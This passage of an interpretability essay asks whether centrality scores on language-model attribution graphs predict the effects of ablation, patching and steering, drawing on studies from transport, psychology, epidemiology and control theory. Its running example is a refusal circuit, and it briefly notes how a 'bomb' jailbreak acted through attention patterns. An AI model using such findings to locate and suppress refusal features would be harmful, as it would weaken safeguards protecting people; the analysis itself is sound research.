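Bockholt and Zweig tested betweenness against records of real journeys. Two of their datasets cover airline passengers in the United States and public transport passengers in London. The other two come from games in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another or turn one three-letter word into another by changing a letter at a time. Bockholt and Zweig replaced the assumptions in the betweenness formula with recorded behaviour, first separately and then together. One version still used shortest paths but counted only pairs of nodes that people had travelled between. Another used the routes people took but weighted all pairs equally as far as possible.

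The overall rankings were fairly robust. Correlations between standard betweenness and the versions with real data ranged from 0.49 to 0.92, and most were above 0.7. But individual nodes moved a lot. The gap between a node's best and worst position averaged 15% of the ranking for the airline data and 29% for the word game. Nodes near the top moved too. Anchorage had the second-highest standard betweenness of 415 places in the airline network, because more than half of Alaska's airports connect to the rest of the country only through it. It fell in every version that used real journeys, since few passengers fly to Alaska. In the word game, "art" rose from 111th to 2nd when the count used the players' own routes.

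A shortest-path measure can misrank nodes when the edge weights leave something out. In the London data, Holborn station was outside the top 100 on standard betweenness but in the top ten when Bockholt and Zweig counted real routes. The edges recorded travel time between stations but not the time it takes to change trains, so the algorithm chose routes with changes that real passengers avoided. The ranking also depended on how edges were defined. Baker Street came first on standard betweenness when edges joined neighbouring stations, but King's Cross came first when they joined any two stations on the same line. Switching to a cross-layer transcoder changes the edges of an attribution graph in a similar way.

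The high correlations offer little reassurance about language models. Bockholt and Zweig chose transfers in which people head for a destination, so all four datasets come close to what betweenness assumes. A language model fits those assumptions much less closely.

### Which measure matches a forward pass?

In Borgatti's terms, a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, is a broadcast along every available path. Later layers take their input from the residual stream without depleting it, so a contribution to one later feature doesn't change the contributions to others. Contributions can be positive or negative, and a feature activates only if their total exceeds its threshold.

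Betweenness fits worst because it counts only shortest paths, while a forward pass uses every path. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to the output directly and 1 through each of ten intermediate features. If every edge has a length of 1, the direct edge is the only shortest path, so the intermediate features get no credit for this pair of nodes, even though together they carry 10 of the 12 units. Turning weights into distances might make one of the indirect paths the shortest, but betweenness would still ignore the rest.

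In an unpruned graph, nearly every feature has an unweighted betweenness close to zero, because nearly every shortest path is a single edge. If one feature can affect a second, and the second can affect a third, then the first can usually affect the third directly through the residual stream or attention heads. Pruning removes many of these direct edges and so creates most of the differences in betweenness. A feature's score may therefore depend more on the pruning threshold than on the model.

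The assumption of equal traffic between all pairs of nodes is also wrong. In *Process-driven betweenness centrality measures* (2018), Bockholt and Zweig studied a sliding-block puzzle in which each node was an arrangement of the blocks. Of 132,132 pairs of nodes, only 20 could be the start and end of a solution. Similarly, only paths that reach the refusal token can help explain a refusal. Betweenness restricted to those paths would still count only the shortest ones.

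An alternative, flow betweenness, uses all the independent paths between two nodes, as Freeman, Borgatti and White describe in *Centrality in valued graphs* (1991). It treats edge weights as capacities and measures the maximum flow through them. But the weight of an attribution edge is the amount that one feature actually contributed to another on a particular prompt.

**Degree and strength.** These measures fit the way a model copies signals, but they count only a feature's direct edges. A feature could have strong edges to many others that have no effect on the output, and its strength would be just as high as if they all promoted a refusal.

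**PageRank.** PageRank follows all paths, but it splits a feature's score among the later features it contributes to, whereas the model sends the feature's full output to each of them. Suppose a feature contributes 4 to each of two later features. When PageRank follows the arrows, each gets half of the score the feature passes on. If the feature also contributed 4 to a third feature, each would get only one third of the score, although the first two would still receive 4 in the model. PageRank therefore undervalues the targets of features that contribute to many others. Reversing the arrows helps, because PageRank then divides the credit for a feature's activation among its sources, and that activation is a sum of contributions. PageRank's random jumps still have no counterpart in the model.

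**The influence score.** The influence score also divides credit backwards, and it has no jumps. If every edge were positive and every feature's activation equalled the sum of its incoming edges, it would fit a forward pass exactly. To see why, take a path from feature $v$ through feature $t$ to an output with logit $\ell$. The product of the shares along the path is

$$\frac{a_v\,w_{v\to t}}{a_t}\times\frac{a_t\,w_{t\to \text{out}}}{\ell} = \frac{a_v\,w_{v\to t}\,w_{t\to \text{out}}}{\ell}$$

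The intermediate feature's activation cancels, and the same happens on longer paths. Adding up all the paths gives the signed path sum divided by the logit, so the two measures would rank the features in the same order.

Negative edges break this match. The influence score divides by the sum of the absolute inputs, which is larger than the activation when some inputs are negative, so the terms no longer cancel. The score also ignores signs when it adds up paths, which is why the format feature in the worked refusal graph ranked second despite having no net effect. Borgatti's typology doesn't help because it has no flow in which one unit cancels another.

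**Signed path sums.** If we put the signed weights between active features into a matrix $W$, the signed path sum has the same form as Alpha-centrality with $\alpha = 1$:

$$c_v = a_v\,\big[(I-W)^{-1}\big]_{v,\text{out}}$$

The inverse adds up every path from $v$ to the output without splitting the flow at branches, and paths with opposite signs can cancel. This fits a forward pass best. It also solves the airport problem, at least within the graph. If attention patterns stay fixed and every other feature stays on the same side of its threshold, removing a feature removes exactly the signed amount that passed through it, because nothing takes another route.

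That condition is doubtful for ablation, which can be a large change. Suppose a feature has inputs of 50 and −49, so its activation is 1, and it contributes 1 to the output. The source that supplies the 50 has a signed path sum of 50. But removing that source lowers the output by only 1, because the feature switches off and can't go below zero. Signed path sums can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a single ablation when large contributions nearly cancel.

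| | Routes | At a branch | Uses signs? | Responds to thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | All paths | Copies | Yes | Yes |
| Degree and strength | Single edges | Copies | No | No |
| Betweenness | Shortest paths | Takes one route | No | No |
| PageRank | All paths | Divides | No | No |
| Influence score | All paths, backwards | Divides credit among sources | No | No |
| Signed path sum | All paths | Copies | Yes | Only as they stood on the prompt |

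### What does the graph leave out?

Even a measure that fits the graph perfectly can miss effects that have no path in the graph. The standard method freezes attention patterns, so the graph omits a feature's effect on where attention heads attend. In the "bomb" jailbreak, the "new sentence" features affected the refusal mainly by changing attention patterns, which a path sum with frozen attention could not have predicted.

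Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They say the missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts, because the main question is often why a head attended to one token and not another. Their method starts from the attention score, the number that determines how strongly a head attends from one position (the query) to another (the key). They break the residual stream at each position down into features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

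$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the same for a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is one of the head's matrices. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and their weight is 1, the pair adds 6 to the score. Removing either feature removes all 6. An ordinary edge joins one source to one target, so it can't represent this joint effect, and neither can any centrality measure that uses only ordinary edges.

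One example from Kamath and colleagues is a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that name. The new method attributed that attention to features at the "Sally" token for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed these features only from the attention score calculations of selected heads, between 3% and 10% of the model's total. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Any score computed on the standard graph would assign this intervention no effect, because it directly changed only attention scores, which the graph holds fixed.

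Sometimes the attention heads carry the information that distinguishes two answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The two cases differ clearly in which heads carry the edges from features on the word "banana" to the features that judge the statement. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. The features on "banana" are fairly general in both cases, and the differences between them don't explain the two answers. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A ranking of features alone could easily miss this, because the heads aren't nodes in the graph.

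Kamath and colleagues had to change the graph to show which attention heads carry each edge, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at each layer from a small number of active features, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. However, effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may be accurate only very close to the original prompt. The change also affects centrality, because a contribution that used to skip ten layers in one edge now passes through features at every layer. This changes degrees and shortest paths even though the model is the same.

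The new method doesn't fully explain attention patterns either. A head's attention to one token depends on its scores for all the others, because its attention weights must sum to a fixed total. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions to those scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. A feature that prevents a refusal by drawing attention away from a harmful word could therefore go unnoticed.

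Error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so any path that runs through the missing part of the computation appears to start at the error node. Suppose a feature contributes 4 to a refusal through other features, and another 2 through a part of the MLP that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The signed path sum is 4 for the feature and 2 for the error node, but ablating the feature in the real model would lower the refusal by 6. If the hidden contribution were −4, the feature would still score 4, but ablating it would have no effect. A high score for an error node shows only that something important happened at that layer and position.

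Explaining attention doesn't remove this problem. On the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the model attends to option B partly because "correct answer" features are active on it. Reducing those features on B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

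## Does centrality predict the effect of interventions in other networks?

Researchers in psychology, public health and physics have mostly found that central nodes are not good places to intervene, or not reliably so. Some of these failures come from problems that attribution graphs don't have, such as edges estimated from questionnaires. Others come from signs, thresholds and changing states, which language models also have. In a few studies, researchers found scores that work very well, usually because they had chosen the score to fit the system.

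### Networks estimated from data

Some psychologists think of a mental disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another, as when poor sleep makes someone irritable. They can rarely observe these causal links directly, so they estimate a network from many patients' answers, joining two symptoms with an undirected edge if they remain correlated after adjusting for all the others. Many studies then suggest treating the most central symptoms because the improvement might spread to the others.

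Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested this idea on simulated systems whose causal structure they knew. They generated random directed acyclic graphs with 10 to 50 nodes, in which each node's value was a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. They estimated an undirected network from 5,000 observations of each system, then computed degree, strength, betweenness, closeness (how near a node is to all the others) and eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high scores.

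To measure a node's true causal effect, they cut its outgoing edges and replaced the values it sent along them with random values from the same distribution. This resembles an ablation that replaces a feature's activation with its value on another input. However, their measure counts changes anywhere in the network, whereas a study of refusal measures one outcome.

The average rank correlation between centrality and causal effect was typically between 0.3 and 0.5. In networks of 30 or more nodes, it fell as the network became denser and eventually turned negative. The correlation for eigenvector centrality instead rose with density. In most settings, choosing the most central node was no better than choosing at random for finding the most influential one.

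Much of this failure comes from differences between the true graph and the estimated one. The estimated graph has no arrows, so a node that is only affected by others can look as central as a node that affects them. It also has extra edges between nodes that share an effect. If the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on, so rain and sprinklers are related once we know whether the grass is wet, although neither causes the other.

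Neither problem applies to an attribution graph. Its edges are directed, and researchers compute them from the model's weights and activations, so two features don't get an edge just because they tend to be active together. The problem of missing direction can return if the centrality score ignores which way the edges point. Total strength, for instance, gives a high score to a feature with large inputs and almost no outputs.

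The favourable result for eigenvector centrality doesn't transfer to attribution graphs either. Dablander and Hinne's edge weights averaged 0.3, so most were positive. When they drew weights that averaged zero, eigenvector centrality lost its steep positive trend, and attribution graphs have many negative edges. Attribution graphs are also acyclic, so their eigenvalues are all zero, and eigenvector centrality can't usefully rank their nodes unless we ignore the direction of the edges, which brings back the original problem.

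### Do central symptoms predict recovery?

Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, used records of 710 male Israeli veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose 17 symptoms were scored before and after treatment. For each symptom, they calculated how strongly its improvement was associated with improvement in all the others. If central symptoms drive the rest, this association should be stronger for central symptoms.

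They tested strength, expected influence and predictability as centrality measures on networks estimated from the pre-treatment scores. Expected influence is strength with the signs kept, so positive and negative edges can cancel. Predictability is how much of a symptom's variation its neighbours account for. They also tested two properties that don't require a network, the symptom's average severity and how many patients didn't have it.

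The table shows how each measure correlates with the link between a symptom's improvement and improvement in the other symptoms, first for clinicians' ratings and then for patients' own. "Amnesia" is difficulty remembering parts of the trauma, which is known to behave differently from other PTSD symptoms.

| Measure | Clinicians, all symptoms | Clinicians, no amnesia | Patients, all symptoms | Patients, no amnesia |
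|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Patients without the symptom | −0.86 | −0.69 | −0.84 | −0.61 |

Expected influence was the only centrality measure with a statistically significant correlation, and that correlation depended on one unusual symptom. Average severity did better in every column. Three earlier studies, with 195 to 306 participants, had more encouraging results. In one of them, on grief, strength centrality had a correlation of 0.66, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.18 to 0.89.

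None of this is strong evidence for or against centrality as a predictor. Each symptom is one observation, so the correlations use only 17 data points, and Spiller and colleagues calculate that detecting even a large effect would require at least 21. Nobody intervened on one symptom at a time, and the network's structure changed during treatment. When Spiller and colleagues wrote, no study had compared a treatment aimed at central symptoms with one aimed at other symptoms.

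In *SymPerturb converts symptom-network structure into testable intervention priorities*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered symptoms one at a time, but only in a statistical model of 22 simulated symptoms. Their combined score for each symptom's usefulness as a target had a rank correlation of 0.52 with strength centrality. They call this ranking provisional because they have since revised the score.

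Attribution graphs avoid most of these weaknesses because a researcher can ablate hundreds of features one by one. The comparison with average severity still applies, with a feature's activation as the nearest equivalent. Activation is already a factor in the weight of every outgoing edge. If centrality predicts ablation effects no better than activation alone, the graph adds nothing to the prediction. As with amnesia, a few unusual nodes, such as features on the prompt's first token, could also produce a correlation that vanishes among the rest.

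### Different drawings of the same system

Adding arrows to a network doesn't solve every problem with centrality. A causal loop diagram shows what people believe causes what in a system, with a plus or minus on each arrow. Public health researchers use these diagrams to look for leverage points, the places where a small change could shift the whole system. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (Crielaard, Quax and colleagues, 2023) found 29 papers that had picked leverage points with network scores, 22 of them published since 2021. Some used the results to recommend policies.

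Crielaard and colleagues took a diagram of how body weight and social norms affect each other and drew four defensible alternatives. In the original, people's eating depended on the gap between their body mass index (BMI) and their ideal:

$$\text{gap} = \text{BMI} - \text{ideal BMI}, \qquad \text{food intake} = c \times \text{gap}$$

One alternative removed the gap as a separate node and drew arrows straight from BMI and ideal BMI to food intake. The equations are the same, so a simulation would give identical results. Another added intermediate steps, such as total energy intake.

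Rankings by undirected closeness and by betweenness, both directed and undirected, differed across the five diagrams. Rankings by directed closeness were mostly consistent. Adding the intermediate steps moved a person's own BMI above the group's norm on betweenness, which would favour helping individuals to diet over a campaign aimed at the whole community. Crielaard and colleagues didn't simulate any interventions, so we don't know which ranking was most accurate, but if two diagrams of the same system produce different rankings, at least one ranking is wrong.

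This objection applies almost unchanged to attribution graphs, because switching to another transcoder also adds or removes intermediate nodes. Signed path sums can stay the same under some of these changes. For example, if we split one edge into two steps and keep the total contribution the same, the source's path sum doesn't change, but its betweenness may. Path sums do change if the new transcoder leaves a different part of the computation in its error nodes.

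Crielaard and colleagues also object that centrality scores don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. A factor that increases both something we want and something we don't may be central yet useless as a target. A feature that promotes refusal of both harmful and harmless requests would have the same problem. They add that a ranking of single nodes can't be used to predict what happens when we change two at once. For example, removing the format feature in the worked refusal graph matters only once the suppressor is gone.

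Another of their complaints mostly doesn't apply to attribution graphs. The nodes of a causal loop diagram can be as different as a person's metabolism and a national advertising campaign, so their effects have no common scale. The edges of an attribution graph do have one, because each is a contribution to the input of its target. But features can overlap in meaning, so ablating one may leave much of the same information in its neighbours.

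### Gentle and drastic interventions

A node's importance can also depend on how strongly we intervene on it. In *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features*, van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2021) showed this with the Ising model, in which each node is in one of two states and tends to copy the majority of its neighbours, with some random noise. They simulated 16 random networks of 10 nodes and one small network of depressive symptoms, at three levels of noise.

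In a soft intervention, they nudged a node towards one state but let its neighbours keep influencing it. In a hard one, they fixed its state. They later released the node and added up, over time, how far the rest of the system differed from its normal behaviour. They then checked whether the node with the largest effect was also the one with the highest degree, betweenness, closeness or eigenvector centrality.

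The centrality measures often misidentified the most influential node for soft interventions but did much better for hard ones. In the symptom network at medium noise, the most influential symptom under a soft intervention was sadness. Under a hard intervention it was feeling disliked, which only one of the four centrality measures, betweenness, identified.

Soft interventions on hubs have little effect because a hub's neighbours keep it in its current state. Eight neighbours in the same state exert a combined force of 8 on a node, so an added force of 1 hardly changes its behaviour. The same added force has much more effect on a node with two neighbours. Fixing a hub's state overrides the force from its neighbours, and the hub's many connections then increase the intervention's effect. The comparison would also have come out differently if every intervention had changed a node's probabilities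 by the same amount, instead of applying the same force.

An ablation is a hard intervention, since it fixes a feature's activation whatever its inputs are. The Ising result still doesn't show that centrality should work well for ablations, because its mechanism doesn't transfer to attribution graphs. An Ising hub and its neighbours keep influencing each other, but within one forward pass later features can't change an earlier one. Steering therefore moves a highly connected feature as easily as any other.

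The finding that the ranking depends on the intervention does transfer. If the refusal token leads the next most likely token by 5 logits, lowering its logit by 1 leaves the model's first word unchanged, but lowering it by 6 changes it. So no feature might appear to matter under a weak intervention, while several might under a strong one on the same prompt. But strong interventions can also push a system into behaviour that it would never show by itself, as van Elteren and colleagues point out.

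They also tried a score that uses no edges and measures how much information a node's state carries about the whole system at other times. With this score, they identified the most influential node far more often than with centrality for soft interventions, but not for hard ones.

### A score that fits the system

The best results for centrality come from Klemm, Serrano and colleagues (2010), in *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics*. They started from the rule by which a system changes, and worked out what score that rule implies. Let $x$ list the values of all the nodes, and let $M$ be a matrix of how each node's value affects the others' rates of change:

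$$\dot{x} = Mx$$

Suppose the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is zero, so that disturbances neither grow forever nor die out completely. Then there is a row vector $c$ with $cM = 0$, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}(c \cdot x) = cMx = 0$$

The quantity $c \cdot x$ therefore never changes. The final state depends on the starting state only through this quantity, in which $c_i$ is the weight of node $i$'s starting value. If $c_1$ is 3 and $c_2$ is 1, a small change to the first node alters the final state three times as much as the same change to the second. Klemm and colleagues call $c_i$ the node's dynamical influence.

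They tested it on a simulated epidemic in a well-known network of 34 karate club members, infecting one person at a time and recording how far the disease spread. At the critical infection rate, which separates small outbreaks from large ones, dynamical influence had a rank correlation of 0.97 with outbreak size, compared with 0.86 for degree and 0.79 for betweenness. The gap was much wider in a simulation of coupled oscillators arranged like the regions of a macaque's cortex. There, dynamical influence had a correlation of 0.97 with how quickly an outside signal at a node could synchronize the whole system, compared with −0.09 for betweenness.

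The voter model, in which people copy their neighbours' opinions, shows most clearly that a network's structure alone doesn't determine which nodes matter. If each step picks a random pair of neighbours and one copies the other, everyone has the same influence, however many neighbours they have. If each step instead picks a random person in the same network, who then copies a random neighbour, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours.

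Even in epidemics, the best centrality score depends on the infection rate and on whether people are being infected or vaccinated. Degree predicted the size of outbreaks better than dynamical influence did when the infection rate was far above or below the critical value. When Klemm and colleagues vaccinated people instead of infecting them, they reduced outbreaks most by choosing those with the highest degree or betweenness.

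The distinction is relevant to refusals. Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model refuse. Amplifying one of them on a harmless request could cause a refusal, but ablating it on a harmful request might not prevent one, because the other feature is still active. A single ranking of features by centrality may therefore not predict both effects.

We can't use dynamical influence on an attribution graph because it counts walks that go on indefinitely, and every walk in an acyclic graph ends. But the same approach, applied to a forward pass, leads to the signed path sum. Klemm and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to expect signed path sums to help predict the effects of interventions, and a much weaker reason to expect this of PageRank or betweenness.

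### When the least central nodes are best

Control theory asks a more ambitious question: how much energy does it take to steer a whole system into any state we choose? Suppose the system follows $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$, apart from inputs that we can add at a few control nodes. If the matrix $B$ marks those nodes, the controllability Gramian after $T$ steps is

$$W = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} A^{\tau} B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^{\tau}$$

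It adds up how far our inputs reach in every direction. Reaching the hardest target of length 1 takes energy $1/\lambda_{\min}(W)$, where $\lambda_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $W$. If that eigenvalue is 0.01, the energy is 100.

Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, proved an upper bound on this eigenvalue, which implies that many large networks whose nodes are all about equally central are hard to control. They then simulated two kinds of random network and put controls on a third of the nodes, choosing those with the highest PageRank, those with the lowest, or a random selection. The lowest-ranked nodes worked best in both kinds, which the researchers hadn't expected and could not explain.

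One possible reason is that central nodes are easy to move through their neighbours, while nodes at the edge are hard to reach unless we control them directly. If so, the result depends on the goal being to reach every possible state. Someone who wants to change a refusal only needs to move the model in one direction, so it doesn't matter to them whether some obscure feature is hard to reach. The simulations also used linear systems with no negative edges. They refute the assumption that central nodes must be the best controls, but they give little reason to look for refusal features among the nodes with the lowest PageRank.

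### Signs and states that change

A simpler control score asks how large a response we get from pushing one node. Average controllability pushes node $j$ by one unit and adds up the squared size of the response at each step:

$$AC_j = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \lVert A^{\tau} e_j \rVert^2$$

Here $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 for node $j$ and 0 for all the others. Because the formula uses the same matrix $A$ at every step, it assumes that nodes always affect one another in the same way. *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) examines what happens when these effects change. Its alternative score replaces the powers of $A$ with a product of matrices, one for each step, which describe how small changes spread from the system's current state. When the system is linear and its rules are constant, the two scores are equal.

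They compared both scores with the true effects of pushing nodes in simulated nonlinear systems. When the rules stayed the same or drifted smoothly, the fixed-matrix score did about as well as the new one. The new score did much better when an important path switched between positive and negative for long periods. In moderately or highly nonlinear systems of this kind, its rank correlation with the true effects was about 0.93, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the fixed-matrix score. In a separate example, the difference disappeared when they removed only the change of sign.

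If a path has a weight of +2 half the time and −2 the other half, its average weight is zero. The path doesn't show up in a score based on the average, even though a push always has an effect of size 2.

A graph of a single prompt avoids this mistake because it uses the activations and attention patterns from that prompt, but averaging graphs over many prompts can reintroduce it. For example, a feature for medical language might support a refusal when someone asks about poisons and an answer when someone asks about a prescription. Its signed average could be close to zero even though it matters on both prompts. Averaging absolute values would keep the feature in the ranking but hide that its effect changes direction between prompts.

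Thresholds and other limits can make centrality a poor guide to influence even when no sign changes. Kuskova and colleagues built a six-node system in which each node's output levels off as its input grows. The hub had 46% of the total influence at first, but only 15% once its targets were near their limits. The wiring didn't change, so a score based on fixed weights would have ranked the hub the same both times. Similarly, a language model feature can block a path when one prompt leaves it well below its threshold and open that path when another prompt pushes it above.

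Even the new score got worse when the pushes were very large. With changing signs, its correlation with the true effects fell from about 0.94 to 0.88. In nearly linear systems, it fell to 0.77, while the simpler score's correlation was 0.92. Both scores describe small changes around a particular state. Signed path sums do too, so they should predict the effect of slightly weakening a feature better than the effect of ablating it.

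## What do ablation and patching measure, and what is a fair test of centrality?

To test whether central nodes matter, we need a measure of how much each node matters. Ablation can provide one, but its result depends on what replaces the node's activation and on how the rest of the model responds. In the worked refusal graph, for example, ablating R can lower the refusal logit by 7, 4 or 2.

### What replaces the activation?

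The kinds of ablation differ in where the replacement value comes from:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt that differs only in the respect we care about. It is activation patching with a carefully chosen source.
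- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant changes the model's outputs least on average.

Steering often takes a component's contribution well beyond its usual range instead of removing it.

Suppose we pair the harmful request in the worked graph with a harmless one in the same format, on which H is inactive. R's activation is 7 on the harmful request and 3 on the harmless one. Zero ablation therefore lowers the logit by 7, while patching in the harmless value lowers it by 4. Mean ablation lowers it by 2 if the mean is taken over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, because R's mean activation is then 5. With nine harmless requests for every harmful one, the mean is 3.4 and the logit falls by 3.6.

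Zero ablation removes everything R contributes, including the 3 units that the format supplies on any request. Patching removes only the part of R's contribution that differs between the two requests, which is usually the part we want to measure when studying a refusal. P has the same activation on both requests, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most ablations mix two effects. Deletion takes away information that later layers need. Spoofing puts in false or contradictory information, which can confuse those layers in ways that have little to do with the component's job. They reduce spoofing by choosing the constant

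$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,\mathrm{do}(v=a)),\; M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original. A constant tells later layers nothing about the current prompt, so all the component's information about it is still gone.

They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods was therefore spoofing. The methods also ranked components differently. The correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation,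 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. A centrality score could easily agree with one of these rankings and not with another.

In a study of refusals, optimal ablation can make R look unimportant if every prompt is a harmful request. If R has an activation of 7 on all of them, the best constant is also 7, so the ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation fails in the same way, so the prompts need to include requests that the model doesn't refuse.

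### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions. Noising starts from the prompt that produces the behaviour and patches in a component's value from the other prompt. This tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Denoising starts from the other prompt and patches in the component's value from the first. This tests whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour.

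Noising and denoising can give opposite answers. Suppose a model refuses only when features for a dangerous topic and for a request for instructions are both active, which raises the refusal logit by 4. Noising either feature lowers the logit by 4, but denoising either one alone does nothing. If either feature were enough for a refusal, noising one alone would do nothing, and denoising one would raise the logit by 4. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, noising can't recover all the parts of an OR gate and denoising can't recover all the parts of an AND gate. Both methods work when contributions simply add up.

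Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between the two measurements a formula. Let $Y(a, v')$ be the output on prompt $a$ when the component has its value from prompt $a'$, and let $Y(a', v)$ be the reverse. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, v')}_{\text{noising}} \;=\; \underbrace{Y(a', v) - Y(a')}_{\text{denoising}} \;+\; \text{INT}$$

INT, the interaction, measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the refusal example, it is +4 for the AND gate and −4 for the OR gate.

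The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads had a correlation of 0.996. On versions of IOI whose prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is a good reason to test refusals on pairs such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" instead of on unrelated prompts. Because the rankings can differ, a study should also report whether it used noising or denoising, so that readers can tell whether its results show what is necessary for a behaviour, which matters for stopping it, or what is sufficient, which matters for triggering it.

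### Unnatural states

An intervention can leave a model in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1). This new state is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though each coordinate came from a natural state.

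Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including one based on sparse features, moved real models away from their natural states. They consider this harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. The danger is greater with strong steering, and they point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some activations by as much as 15.

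Zero ablation can also be a much more drastic change for one feature than for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. If a component has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its matched partner, then forcing it to the value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

On the dose scale, a feature's original value is +1, its value on the partner prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. H has an activation of 6 on the harmful request and 0 on the harmless one, so zero ablation is a dose of −1, which sets H to its harmless value. R has activations of 7 and 3, so zero ablation is a dose of −2.5, which sets R far below its activation on either prompt. Ranking features by the effect of zero ablation therefore compares doses of different sizes.

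*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, includes a check for unnatural states. It records each component's normal range of activations and flags any patched value more than about two standard deviations away, allowing for correlations between dimensions. This is useful, but it checks each component separately. A patched value of 3 for R would pass, although no ordinary prompt in the example combines an R of 3 with an H of 6.

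### Self-repair

Ablation can put a model in an unnatural state where other parts make up for the missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

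McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect, measured with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, measured with everything else allowed to change in response. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. They warn that a small effect from ablation does not show that a component is unimportant, and they suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation.

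We can add self-repair to the worked graph with a backup feature, B. It receives input from H with a weight of +1 and from R with a weight of −1, so its input is H's activation minus R's. B's activation equals this input when the input is above 3, and is zero otherwise. B connects to the refusal logit with a weight of +1.

On the harmful prompt, B's input is 6 − 7 = −1, so B is inactive and has no node in the attribution graph. Every centrality score is therefore the same as before. If we ablate R, B's input rises to 6 and B becomes active. The logit is then 6 − 3 = 3, so ablating R lowers it by only 1, from 4 to 3. If we ablate R and B together, the logit falls by 7, to −3. R's direct effect is 7 and its total effect is 1.

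| Feature | Influence score | Change in logit when ablated alone | Change when ablated with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.7 | −1 | −7 |
| P | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.4 | −4 | −4 |
| S | 0.3 | +3 | +3 |

The rank correlation between influence score and effect size is 0.4 when we also ablate B and −0.6 when we don't. One silent feature can therefore make a mediocre score look misleading. A small effect from ablating a central node alone doesn't necessarily refute the claim that the node matters.

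Weaker interventions can reveal effects that don't show up under full ablation. If we halve R's activation to 3.5, B's input is only 2.5, so B stays inactive and the logit falls by 3.5, which is more than it falls when we remove R entirely.

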